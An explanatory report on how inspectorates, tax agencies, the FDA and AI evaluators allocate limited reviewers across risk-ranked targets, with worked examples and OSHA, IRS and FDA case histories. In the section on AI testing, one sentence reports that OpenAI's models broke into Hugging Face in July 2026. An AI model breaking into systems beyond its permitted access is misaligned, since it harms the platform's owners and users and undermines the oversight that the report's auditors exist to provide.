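# Allocating scarce auditors and AI evaluators across risk-ranked targets

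## What changes when more targets pass the risk threshold than reviewers can examine?

Risk-based review means choosing what to inspect, audit or test by estimating how much harm each candidate might do. Workplace inspectorates, tax agencies and food regulators have long worked this way, and bodies that test AI models now face the same choice. An organisation typically sets a risk threshold for examining cases, then often finds that the cases above it need more work than its staff can do. US workplace regulators inspect under 1 per cent of the sites they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its members on regulation, says in its inspections toolkit that no inspectorate can effectively cover everything. It wants laws that let inspectorates choose openly by risk, because those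 without such laws choose arbitrarily when they run out of time.

### Terms, and when capacity binds

A *target* is anything that could be reviewed, such as a workplace, a factory, a tax return, a company or an AI model. A *reviewer* is a person who inspects, audits or evaluates targets, and a *reviewer-week* is one reviewer's work for one week. *Capacity* is the number of reviewer-weeks an organisation has in a given period.

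The *risk score* is a number used to rank targets, usually the chance of a serious defect multiplied by the harm it would do. The OECD warns against confusing high risk with a high likelihood of violation. A firm that files its forms late every year is almost certainly in breach but may endanger nobody. A target is *flagged* as deserving review if its score is at or above the *risk threshold*.

*Coverage* is the share of targets, or of total risk, that reviewers reach in a period. Citing an inspector general's findings, Borst (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that US environmental regulators inspected 5,499 of the country's 6,827 large generators of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024. Coverage by count was therefore 81 per cent. Coverage of total risk could be higher or lower, depending on how risky the 1,328 uninspected sites were.

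Write r for a target's risk score, w for the reviewer-weeks that a review of it needs, T for the threshold and K for capacity. Capacity binds when

(sum of w over all targets with r ≥ T) > K.

Whether reviewers can examine every flagged target depends on how many reviewer-weeks the work requires and how many are available, so the number of targets alone does not settle it. Fifty half-day checks fit easily into ten reviewer-weeks, but a single twelve-week examination does not. The time needed per target, w, also depends on how thorough the review is. Braza and Krafve (2013), in *Risk-Based Targeting of Environmental Inspections*, treat how thoroughly to inspect as a separate choice from which facilities to inspect and how often. Staff who cannot examine every flagged target at one depth may be able to do so at a shallower one.

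Six invented targets make the arithmetic concrete. The threshold is 20 and capacity is ten reviewer-weeks.

| Target | Risk score | Reviewer-weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 4 |
| D | 28 | 2 |
| E | 25 | 3 |
| F | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 195 | 21 |

All six pass the threshold. Reviewing them all would take 21 weeks, so capacity binds and the organisation is eleven weeks short.

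### Deserving review and getting it

The threshold determines which targets deserve review, and the allocation rule determines which of them get it. People often conflate these two decisions. The distinction would hardly matter if the organisation had 21 weeks available, because it would review all six targets and the rule would only set the order.

With ten weeks, the choice among targets above the threshold matters a great deal. If reviewers finish every review they start, thirteen different sets of targets fit in the ten weeks and leave no room for another target. Every target in these sets is above the threshold, but the sets cover different shares of the 195 points of risk on the list. A and B carry 90 points (46 per cent), A, D and E carry 103 (53 per cent), and D, E and F, which leave three weeks unused, carry only 75 (38 per cent).

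The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, separates the decision about which workplaces qualify for inspection from the decision about which ones to inspect. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) is the directive for its main programme of planned inspections outside construction. A workplace goes on the list mainly because its rate of injuries that cost days of work or force a change of duties is above a cutoff, with one cutoff for manufacturing and another for everything else. Software then draws workplaces from the list at random in batches of 5 to 50, and each local office sizes its batches by its staff and the area it covers. Offices must inspect the whole list unless a regional administrator authorises fewer inspections after considering available resources.

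In tax, far more returns can pass the risk threshold than auditors examine. *IRS Return Selection* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) narrows its list for small businesses and the self-employed. In fiscal 2013 the main route to a field audit identified about 1.6 million returns as potentially the most non-compliant, and the IRS selected about 77,500 of them, or 5 per cent. Staffing does not explain the whole drop, because classifiers review returns and discard those with little audit potential before a field manager assigns returns to auditors based on available resources.

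*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) distinguishes the fraction of a population that an agency wants to reach, β, from the fraction it can screen, α. For example, an agency may want to reach the poorest 5 per cent but have the means to screen only 1 per cent. With perfect prediction, it would reach α/β of the group, or one fifth, and better scoring could not help the other four fifths.

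Real predictions are imperfect, so better scoring has some value. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare a small increase in α with an equal increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictor explains, in a model where outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions. When α is no larger than β and R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the extra screening finds at least as many additional members of the group as the extra accuracy does. The comparison leaves out cost, so an agency should still buy accuracy if it is cheap enough.

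Raising the threshold from 20 to 35 would leave only A and B flagged, and reviewing them would take exactly the ten weeks available. But A, D and E carry more risk and take the same time. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) proves for fraud detection that the best fixed threshold flags as many transactions on average as inspectors can check. An office able to check 2 per cent of transactions should therefore set the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores. That model assumes every check uses the same amount of capacity, whereas these reviews differ in length.

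Setting the risk threshold to flag only as many cases as reviewers can examine can also go wrong when unflagged cases take up capacity. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services such as hospital screening, where an algorithm flags people and encourages them to ask for an appointment, but unflagged people can ask too. In its example, 100 people have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each asks with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 otherwise, so flagging the top 40 produces 30 expected requests. With 40 slots, that leaves ten unused, and the best policy is to flag the top 60. With 10 slots, which the hospital assigns at random among those who ask, the best policy is to flag the top 30, even though this produces 25 expected requests.

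Strict matching would do badly in the second case. Ten people would ask even if the hospital flagged nobody, so it would flag nobody, and the people it served would have an average score of 0.50, compared with 0.71 under the best policy. The original top-40 threshold gives 0.70, so ignoring capacity loses little in this case. Inspectorates also receive walk-in requests. OSHA normally puts complaints, deaths and referrals ahead of planned inspections, which leaves fewer weeks for the ranked list than staff numbers would suggest.

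A threshold that moves with staffing also stops measuring danger, because C is equally hazardous whether there are ten weeks of capacity or 21. GAO made this point about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (January 2025). The FDA projected that it could make 1,008 inspections of foreign food plants in fiscal 2024. Its own analysis had put the optimal number at 4,695, and it reads the law as requiring 19,200. The FDA planned around the first figure, and GAO objected that how many inspections it should do mattered more than how many it could do. An organisation that keeps its threshold at 20 can see that it is eleven weeks short. If it raises the threshold to 35, its records no longer show the shortfall, even though C, D, E and F are no safer.

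### People, money, access, skill and time

Counting capacity in reviewer-weeks assumes that staff are the scarce resource. This is mostly true at the FDA, where officials told GAO that workforce was their main constraint. In July 2024 the agency had 432 investigators, which was 90 per cent of the positions it may fill. But the officials also cited visas, language barriers and foreign plants that never answer a notice of inspection. In fiscal 2021, when the pandemic restricted travel, the FDA carried out only 64 foreign inspections.

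More funding would not quickly produce more reviewers. A foreign inspection costs the FDA about $38,700 on average, so going from 1,008 to 4,695 inspections a year would take roughly an additional $143 million annually. Congress could appropriate that in one budget, but a new investigator takes about two years to train, and the FDA's dedicated foreign team had 20 members.

An organisation may be able to audit fewer targets than its headcount suggests, because some auditors lack the expertise or authority for some targets. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models this problem for an organisation with fewer auditors than targets. If each auditor can handle one target, and only a certain group of auditors can audit a given set of targets, the probabilities of auditing those targets cannot add up to more than the number of auditors in the group.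 Hiring more auditors who cannot audit those targets does not raise this limit.

In the six-target example, suppose A and B are chemical plants and the other four targets need an electrical engineer. A chemist and an engineer each supply five of the ten weeks. The chemist can review A or B but not both, and the engineer can review D and E. Adding a second engineer raises capacity to fifteen weeks and makes room for C. But if the chemist reviews A, B has to wait no matter how many engineers the organisation hires. Tax agencies face a milder form of the same problem. According to GAO, IRS revenue agents tend to take the most complex returns, tax compliance officers the simpler ones, and examiners who work by post the simplest.

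Deadlines complicate allocation further, because having ten reviewer-weeks spread over a quarter does not mean having ten people free next week. If A's review must finish within a week, it needs five reviewers at once, and it must be possible to split the work among them.

The few people who test AI models face several of these limits at once. Some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks. They often share one access point with other testers under a usage cap, which a larger team would only reach sooner. Money is also short. A responsible version of one hard cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that time and resources may be the most significant barrier to rigorous outside assessment,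 ahead of problems such as the lack of common standards, and describes assessors working with a fraction of the developers' computing budget, personnel and tools.

A review can be short of both analysts and access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the outside investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). More analysts would have helped with the volume of material but not with the lack of access.

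In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) object to the catch-all phrase "resource gaps" because it leaves the remedy unclear. They argue that an evaluator with reasonable access but no say over what to test lacks control, and that extra resources will not solve this.

### Four aims for the same ten weeks

An allocation rule also needs a purpose, because different aims can lead reviewers to choose different targets. Reviewers may want to find as many serious defects as possible or prevent as much harm as possible. They may also want to learn how common defects are, or to deter bad behavior by making targets aware that they might be reviewed.

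Suppose A's score of 50 comes from a 10 per cent chance of a defect that would do 500 units of harm, while F's 22 comes from an 88 per cent chance of one that would do 25. A reviewer who wants to find defects should choose F, which is more likely to have one and takes two weeks to review rather than five. Braza and Krafve similarly rank facilities by expected violations per hour of inspection. A reviewer who wants to prevent harm would lean towards A, unless A's owner has already begun repairs or would ignore the findings. A target's risk score therefore differs from its *benefit of review*, the harm that reviewing it is expected to prevent.

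The IRS's stated policy puts the behaviour of taxpayers in general ahead of the findings of any single audit. Smith (2017) states in *Interim Guidance on Return Selection Documentation, Approval, and Review Requirements* that the primary objective of selection is the highest degree of voluntary compliance, within "finite examination staffing". An agency with that aim has a reason not to review A and B every year, because the owners of the other four would soon realise that they would not be reviewed.

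Estimating how common defects are requires yet another way of choosing targets. The IRS examines a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, close to line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and it runs its risk-selected audits separately. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested on past audit data whether one selection could both raise revenue and estimate misreporting. Picking only the returns with the highest predicted adjustments brought in good revenue but gave substantially biased estimates, and even a little random selection reduced the bias a great deal. The same bias could affect estimates based on the hazardous-waste inspections. Inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the 5,499 sites they visited, or 85 per cent, but unless they chose those sites at random, the rate among the other 1,328 could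 be quite different.

Some programmes pursue several aims at once. OSHA's inspection list includes workplaces with high injury rates, but also a random sample of workplaces that report low rates, to check that the reports are accurate. It adds a random sample of employers that sent in no data, to discourage others from withholding data to avoid an inspection. Visits to either sample take time that inspectors could have spent at workplaces with high injury rates.

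## How do organisations rank targets by risk?

The six invented targets came with risk scores, but a real organisation has to work out its own, often from patchy records of places its staff have never visited. Some organisations add up points for likelihood and impact. Others go by a single measured outcome, or let experienced staff choose. Tax agencies also fit statistical formulas to the results of past audits, and more recently have trained machine-learning models on tax returns.

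### Points, cutoffs and expert judgement

*Guidance on Risk-Based Inspection*, a manual for inspectorates, describes a points method. The inspectorate first lists the dangers in its sector and assesses how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. It then gives every business points for the danger of its activity, the number of people it could affect and its safety record. A demolition firm gets more points than a plumbing firm, and a firm with a history of accidents gets more than one with a clean record. A business with no known history usually gets a middling score for its record until the first visit. The inspectorate then adds up the points and ranks businesses by the total.

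It can then sort them into bands by fixed cutoffs, such as high risk above 75 points and medium risk from 30 to 75, or by position, such as the top quarter of the list. New systems often start with most businesses in the high-risk band, according to the manual, because inexperienced inspectors hesitate to call anything low-risk. The band then no longer helps inspectors choose between businesses, so they have to go back to the points. Banding by position avoids this, but a quarter of businesses will count as high-risk even if all of them become safer.

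Points for past performance can come from inspection checklists. A Mongolian checklist for food businesses assigns 10 points for poor ventilation and 3 for missing window screens. A business with at least half the possible points counts as high-risk. The Mongolian inspectorate built its ranking system with few resources. One inspector analysed three years of results in spreadsheets on a laptop.

Some organisations grade likelihood and severity separately, then look up the combination in a grid called a risk matrix. The FDA published an example in 2004 in *Risk-Based Method for Prioritizing CGMP Inspections of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sites* (CGMP, "current good manufacturing practice", is the set of quality rules for drug plants). In it, the risk of botulism from canned food is rated medium because botulism is rare but can kill.

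A cutoff on one measured outcome, such as OSHA's injury-rate cutoffs, is simpler still. Anyone with the data can check which workplaces belong on the list. But the list reflects only what the organisation measures. A chemical plant can go years without an injury and still be at risk of a deadly explosion.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to rely on expert judgement to choose which tax returns to audit. Hundreds of its most experienced examiners sorted through millions of returns by hand each year, according to *Individual Returns With Large Business Losses and No Income* (2020), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Examiners applied general guidelines and their own judgement, so selection was uneven. They could not get through every return, and sorting took time away from auditing.

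### Formulas and models for tax returns

In 1963 the IRS put its examiners' experience into a computer system, which flagged more returns than the agency could handle. In 1971 it introduced the discriminant function, which it still uses. In its textbook form, a discriminant function is a weighted sum,

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ.

The x's are measurements of a target, such as the entries on a tax return. The b's are weights chosen to best separate two groups, such as returns that need correcting and returns that do not.

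The IRS develops its scoring formulas from the same random audits that it uses to estimate unpaid tax. Its computers then score each new return. The highest-scoring returns go to field audit staff, who have to find the specific problems themselves because the score reflects the potential for a change in the overall tax bill, not which lines are suspicious.

Before adopting a new formula, the IRS compares it with the old one on three measures. The no-change rate is the share of audits that change the tax bill little or not at all. The average tax change is the average correction per audited return, and the hit rate is the share of audits with a correction above a set amount.

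TIGTA and the IRS disagree about how well the formulas rank returns. TIGTA reported in 2019 that in most classes of return, the highest scores did not lead to the highest assessments. The IRS replied that its random audits supported the formulas. Part of the dispute may be about what the score should predict, since a return can be very likely to need correcting even when the taxpayer owes little.

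In its 2020 report, TIGTA examined 1,142 audited returns on which sole traders reported no business income and losses of at least $100,000. The audits led to an average assessment of $53,183, more than in seven of the ten programmes the IRS's small-business division used to choose returns for field audit. TIGTA recommended more research on such returns, but the IRS declined. The IRS had picked these 1,142 returns for audit, so other returns with large losses might yield less.

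Machine-learning models can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses, such as a deduction that is suspicious only alongside certain kinds of income. A supervised model learns from targets whose results are known, as the discriminant function does. An unsupervised model looks for structure in the data without known results. The IRS chose unsupervised models for the three projects that TIGTA reviewed in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection Models* (2025). One learns how the entries on individual returns usually relate to each other and uses this to detect returns that may be wrong. Another scores each line of a return as well as the whole.

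An unsupervised model can detect a new pattern without waiting for audits to finish, but an unusual return is not necessarily wrong. A farmer who loses a barn to fire will have odd figures that year, while someone who hides half their income may file an ordinary-looking return. IRS managers told TIGTA that automating the sorting had freed 14 staff for audits, which they estimated could bring in $26.1 million a year. That estimate reflects saved staff time and isn't evidence that the model picks better returns. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for checking whether its models worked better than the earlier methods. The IRS agreed to create one, subject to staffing.

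### How the FDA came to rank drug plants

US law used to require the FDA to inspect every registered domestic drug plant at least once every two years. In 2004 the FDA said it no longer had the resources to do so. Over 25 years the number of registered plants had grown by more than 400 per cent, while inspections had fallen by more than 60 per cent. Inspections per plant had therefore dropped by more than 92 per cent.

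Until then, the FDA's district offices had chosen which plants to visit based on what managers knew of each plant's history and how dangerous a manufacturing error there would be. The agency also gave priority to plants that made sterile drugs or other prescription drugs, and to new plants it had never inspected.

To build a more systematic ranking, the FDA asked its own experts what predicts poor drug quality. They suggested more than 70 factors, which the agency grouped under the product, the manufacturing process and the facility, but it left out many of them for lack of usable data. The agency had no database of which processes go wrong most easily, so it surveyed its experts, who ranked common operations, such as mixing and filling, by the risk of losing control of the process and the risk of contamination. It based some of the product weights on recall records, giving more weight to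 types of drug that companies had recalled often and for serious hazards.

The FDA scored each plant on each factor using a short scale, such as 0.1, 1, 2, 3 or 6. By default, a plant's total was a weighted sum of its product, process and facility scores. In a trial on more than 1,500 plants, the totals varied enough for the FDA to rank the plants. The pilot began in fiscal 2005. The FDA expected to use the model to choose about half the plants for routine inspection, while district offices chose the rest. It kept the weights and scores secret to protect its enforcement work.

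In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a risk-based schedule for domestic and foreign plants alike. The current policy is FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), which the agency revised in 2023 and last edited in August 2025. (CDER is the FDA's drug centre.)

| Kind of factor | Fiscal 2005 pilot | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Sterile or not; prescription or over the counter; risk of cross-contamination; recall record of that type of drug | Sterility, dosage form, route into the body, concentration, type of treatment, gap between effective and harmful doses, emergency use, whether it is a biological drug |
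| Process | Experts' rankings of contamination risk and loss of control | No separate entry |
| Plant | Type of site, past violations, time since last inspection | The same, plus inspections by trusted foreign regulators and the compliance record of the country or region |
| People exposed | Volume of output | Patient exposure, partly from amounts that companies report |
| Warning signs | No separate entry | Recalls, companies' defect reports, reports from patients and health professionals |

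To build an inspection list, FDA staff first check the data in the catalogue of plants and run the model to score every plant. They then remove plants whose last inspection found violations serious enough for official action, because a separate enforcement process decides when to reinspect those. They also remove plants under an import alert, which allows the FDA to stop their products at the border. They add every plant that has never had a routine inspection, whatever its score.

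The length of the list depends on how many inspections the FDA expects to be able to do. Its inspection office can ask to remove a plant, for example because it has closed, but the drug centre must first confirm the reason. A new plant with a low score can take the place of an older plant with a higher one. This makes some sense, because the score of a plant with no inspection record is less reliable.

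### Vacancies and overdue plants

The pandemic also added a backlog of inspections to the list. The FDA made 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36 per cent fewer than the 1,671 it made in fiscal 2019, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). FDA officials blamed a shortage of investigators. Vacancies rose from 25 in November 2021 to 73 in fiscal 2023, according to GAO data reported by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, and had fallen to 51 by June 2024. From the start of fiscal 2022 to June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into a general pool of about 230 positions and lost the same number. Seven of its nine positions in China were vacant.

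The FDA might have to do fewer inspections in the short run to keep its investigators. They can spend up to 75 per cent of their time travelling, and GAO lists travel and workload among the reasons they leave. The FDA had no full plan to address either problem, because the possible solutions might have left it unable to meet its inspection needs.

The FDA had not returned to about 2,000 drug plants since before the pandemic, according to an Associated Press analysis that Fortune (2024) published. They made up 42 per cent of the 4,700 registered plants that the agency had reviewed before May 2019. FDA guidelines treat five years without an inspection as a significant risk and call for a "mandatory" visit. But GAO found that visits to overdue plants had left fewer resources for the plants that the model ranked as most dangerous. For fiscal 2024 the FDA planned shorter inspections of some low-risk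 plants. The share of planned inspections at higher-risk plants then rose for the first time since the pandemic began.

The FDA has since increased its inspections, from 972 in fiscal 2024 to 1,248 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. Almost all of the increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose from 540 to 546. The agency's catalogue had 5,953 plants, including 1,704 makers of medical gases that it ranks separately.

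The FDA still has a staffing problem. In February 2026, GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* reported that the FDA had still not carried out GAO's recommendations on keeping investigators, and that the health department had proposed cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025. The FDA described new hiring efforts in March 2026, but GAO kept its recommendation open. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency was still recovering from the staff losses of 2025. Its count of over 1,000 open jobs is not limited to inspectors.

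### Noise, grades and bad data

A single year's results can make a safe target look dangerous. Suppose 1,000 workplaces each employ 50 people and are equally safe, with an average of two injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, about 53 of the workplaces will have five or more in a given year by chance. A cutoff of five would flag those 53, but the next year they would average two injuries again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. It affects small workplaces most. A workplace of 500 people with the same injury rate would average 20 injuries a year and would almost never reach 50, the same rate as five among 50 people.

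Real workplaces do differ in safety, so a high count carries some information. A better estimate lies between the workplace's own count and the group average:

estimate = group average + w × (own count − group average),

where w is the variance in true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. Suppose workplaces' true averages vary around two injuries a year with a variance of 1, and chance adds a variance of 2. Then w is one third, and the best estimate for a workplace that reports five injuries is three a year. If it averages five over three years, the chance variance falls to two thirds, w rises to 0.6 and the estimate is 3.8. An inspector who visits after one year with five injuries should therefore expect about three the next year, even if the visit achieves nothing.

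Multiplying likelihood and severity grades can put targets in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood grades of 2 and 4 mean chances of 1 and 20 per cent, and severity grades of 3 and 5 mean 100 and 10,000 units of harm. Target X has likelihood 2 and severity 5, while target Y has likelihood 4 and severity 3. Y ranks higher, with a score of 12 to X's 10, but the expected harm is 100 units for X and 20 for Y.

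Adding grades can also make the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. With the FDA's sample numbers, a plant that gets 6, 1 and 1 totals 8, while a plant that gets 3, 3 and 3 totals 9. If the top grade were worth 8 instead of 6, the first plant would total 10 and rank above the second. The grades show only which level is worse, so they give no reason to prefer 6 or 8. A sum can also miss dangerous combinations, such as a badly run plant that makes a high-risk drug. In 2004 the FDA was studying whether to add terms for such combinations. The FDA's example grid loses even more information than a sum. It rates a very low chance of death and a very high chance of worry as medium, and gives hospitalisation the same rating as acute illness at every level of probability.

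Risk scores also become outdated. Bennett, in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*, reports that for 14 years the IRS relied on audits of returns from tax year 1988, including to update its discriminant formulas. Formulas based on that data could not reflect ways of underpaying that spread later. The IRS (2008) acknowledges in its manual that patterns of noncompliance change. A drug plant's inspection record can also be years old, and the plant's managers may have changed since. The FDA counts the time since the last inspection, which raises the plant's priority but does not update its record.

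Much of the data comes from the targets themselves. The FDA's fiscal 2026 model used drug amounts that companies had reported, but the FDA found that companies had filed 2024 reports for only 52 per cent of the over-the-counter products they sell without individual approval. If the agency has no other source for the missing amounts, a busy plant could look small. Tax scores have a similar weakness. According to TIGTA, the IRS estimates that people misreport 55 per cent of income where employers withhold no tax and third parties report little or nothing.

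Site visits can correct some of these errors. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) began piloting one-day visits, mostly to lower-risk facilities, and plans to use the results to improve its risk models. Among other things, investigators record where a facility's operations differ from those it registered.

Audits miss problems too. GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS's estimate of individual underreporting rises from $145 billion to $278 billion a year when it accounts for what examiners fail to detect. A model trained on audit results will therefore treat some inaccurate returns as examples of accurate ones.

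### Precision and recall at the capacity limit

When reviewers can reach only part of the list, a useful score puts defective targets near the top. Suppose reviewers can examine k targets and D of all the targets are defective. If they review the k highest scorers and find h defective ones, then

precision at k = h / k, and recall at k = h / D.

Precision is the share of reviews that find a defect, and recall is the share of all defective targets that the reviews find. Take 100 targets, of which 10 are defective. If reviews of the 20 targets with the highest risk scores find six of them, precision is 6/20, or 30 per cent, and recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Twenty random reviews would find two on average, so using the score triples the number found. Even a perfect score could not raise the precision of 20 reviews above 50 per cent, because only ten targets are defective.

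Overall accuracy, the share of all targets that a score classifies correctly, is misleading when defects are rare. If the 20 reviewed targets count as predicted defective and the other 80 as predicted sound, the score classifies six defective targets and 76 sound ones correctly, so its accuracy is 82 per cent. A rule that classified every target as sound would be 90 per cent accurate but would find none of the ten defective targets.

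Measures that cover the whole ranking can mislead as well. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random defective target ranks above a random sound one. Suppose one score puts six of the ten defective targets at the very top and the other four at the very bottom, for an AUC of 0.60. Another puts four at the top and the other six in places 21 to 26, for an AUC of 0.89. With 20 reviews, auditors would find six defective targets using the first score but only four using the second. With 26 reviews, they would find all ten using the second, so the better choice depends on capacity.

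For the same targets and the same number of reviews, precision and recall always rank risk scores in the same order, because recall equals precision times k/D, where k is the number of reviews and D is the number of targets with problems. But precision and recall can move in opposite directions when the number of reviews changes. According to GAO, the share of the FDA's drug inspections that found violations serious enough for official action rose from 13 per cent in fiscal 2019 to 30 per cent in fiscal 2021. Inspections fell from 1,671 to 365, so these rates imply that the FDA found about 217 serious cases in 2019 and 110 in 2021, about half as many despite the higher precision. The higher rate may partly reflect a larger share of inspections that followed up on complaints or other signs of trouble.

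Neither measure accounts for how bad each defect is. If each of the six defects that reviewers found would do 10 units of harm and each of the four they missed would do 100, the reviews found defects responsible for only 60 of 460 units, or 13 per cent of the harm.

Agencies can usually measure precision but not recall. The IRS's hit rate is a form of precision. In fiscal 2025, 18 per cent of the drug inspections that the FDA made or accepted from foreign partners found violations serious enough for official action. To calculate recall, the FDA would also need to know how many uninspected plants had violations that serious.

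## What can an organisation do when too many targets are flagged?

An organisation that flags more targets than it can review has six basic options. It can raise the threshold, take the highest scores first, draw lots, rotate through the targets over several years, review each one less deeply, or let a queue build. Most programmes mix these, and OSHA has used nearly all of them in a single programme.

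### The price of each option

The six invented targets, A to F, have risk scores of 50, 40, 30, 28, 25 and 22. Full reviews of all six would take 21 weeks, but the organisation has ten.

*Raising the threshold* to 35 leaves only A and B flagged. This is the easiest option to run, since nobody has to choose between flagged targets, but it hides the shortfall. A moving cutoff can also flag a target in one year and not another, even if its risk has not changed. In 2006, OSHA's priority list covered workplaces where at least 12 injuries or illnesses per 100 full-time workers led to missed days of work or a change of duties, according to ISHN's *OSHA to take aim on high hazard work sites*. By 2008 the cutoff was 11. A workplace with a steady rate of 11.5 could therefore be off the list in 2006 and on it in 2008.

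*Taking the highest scores first* also selects A and B, but the other four stay on the list, so managers can see what they have missed. But this rule ignores how long each review takes. Ranking by score per reviewer-week would pick D, F and A, whose scores total 100 instead of 90 and which take only nine weeks to review. Under either ranking, if scores barely change, the targets near the bottom could go years without a review.

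*Drawing lots* gives every flagged target a chance. Suppose the organisation draws the six names in random order and reviews each in turn, skipping any that no longer fits into the ten weeks. On average it covers 87 points, three fewer than if it reviewed A and B. A, B and C each have a 38 per cent chance of review, while D, E and F each have 55 per cent because short reviews are easier to fit in. The lottery does this well only because A and B take so long to review. If every review took five weeks, reviewing A and B would still cover 90 points, but reviewing two targets drawn at random would cover 65 on average.

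*Rotation* eventually reaches every target. With ten weeks a year, the organisation needs three years to review all six, because the reviews take 21 weeks in total. But it then reviews A no more often than F, and a target that becomes dangerous just after its review stays dangerous until its next turn. Reviewing A every year would leave five weeks a year for the other five targets, which need 16 weeks in total, so their cycle would stretch to four years.

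*Shallower reviews* would cover all six targets at once if each took 48 per cent of its normal time. They would deal with more risk than full reviews of A, D and E, which carry 103 points, only if a shortened review dealt with more than 53 per cent of the risk that a full one would. That is possible where the usual defect is a missing guard rail, but unlikely where reviewers have to reconstruct falsified records. A target that passes a quick check may also look safer than it is.

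A letter costs even less than a short visit. *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* (2012), an audit by the Department of Labor's inspector general, describes how California's workplace regulator wrote to employers with high injury-compensation costs to ask for a written plan to reduce injuries. The regulator used the replies to decide whom to put on its inspection lists. Federal OSHA sent letters to about 15,000 employers with high injury rates, urging them to seek advice. Officials said requests for consultations rose as a result.

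*Letting a queue build* makes sense after a temporary surge. If the overload is permanent, the queue keeps growing. If a similar batch of six targets arrived every quarter, with ten weeks available to review each batch, the backlog after a year would be 44 weeks, more than the organisation's annual capacity of 40. The reasons for review also become outdated. In 2010 and 2011 OSHA inspected 51 workplaces it had selected between 2002 and 2007. They had lower injury rates than those it selected in 2010 (9.6 against 11.0 per 100 workers) and received fewer citations (4.4 against 5.7 per workplace). The Toledo office closed one case from 2002 because the company had gone out of business.

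### How OSHA drew lots from 1999 to 2014

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme combined a ranking with a lottery. Each year, according to the online appendix to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. A workplace could qualify on either of two rates, both per 100 full-time workers. One counted injuries and illnesses that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer, and the other counted only those that led to days off.

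| 2008 programme | Days off, restricted duties or transfer | Days off only |
|---|---|---|
| Primary list | 11 or more | 9 or more |
| Secondary list | 7 to 11 | 5 to 9 |
| National average for private industry, 2006 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The 2008 lists used injury data from 2006. That year's primary list initially had about 3,800 workplaces, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Unveils its Site-Specific Targeting Plan for 2008* (2008). The national averages come from ISHN's *OSHA announces 2008 site-specific targeting plan*. From 2009, OSHA set separate cutoffs for manufacturing, nursing homes and everything else.

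OSHA then sent each of its 81 area offices the names of the primary-list workplaces in its area. If an office expected to inspect them all, it did so. Otherwise, it entered the number it could manage, and OSHA's software drew that many at random. If the office finished before the next year's list arrived, it entered another number and the software drew again from the remaining names. It could not start its secondary list until it had at least attempted to inspect every workplace on the primary list. Offices therefore started with the higher-rate list, but within a list a workplace with a rate of 30 had the same chance of being drawn as one with a rate of 11.

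Many offices did not need the lottery for their primary lists. Figures from Johnson and colleagues imply that, between 2001 and 2010, offices in the states that federal OSHA regulates assigned inspectors to 61 per cent of primary-list entries and 13 per cent of secondary-list entries. Offices that used the lottery to select part of their primary list accounted for 39 per cent of the primary-list assignments. Most of the others came from offices that assigned inspectors to all or nearly all of their list.

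The draws that Johnson and colleagues studied did not permanently settle which workplaces would be inspected. By the end of the calendar year of the draw, inspectors had visited 18 per cent of the workplaces the software picked, and by the end of the next year they had visited 73 per cent. Within four years of the draw year, they had also visited 28 per cent of those it passed over, so for some workplaces losing the draw meant a delay.

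By the time of the inspector general's audit, the programme was reaching a smaller share of its primary list. From August 2010 to September 2011, OSHA inspected 1,813 of the 8,655 workplaces on its two lists, or 21 per cent. The audit's headline figure, that 84 per cent of targeted workplaces went uninspected, is less fair to OSHA because it includes 5,172 workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes and had no duty to take part.

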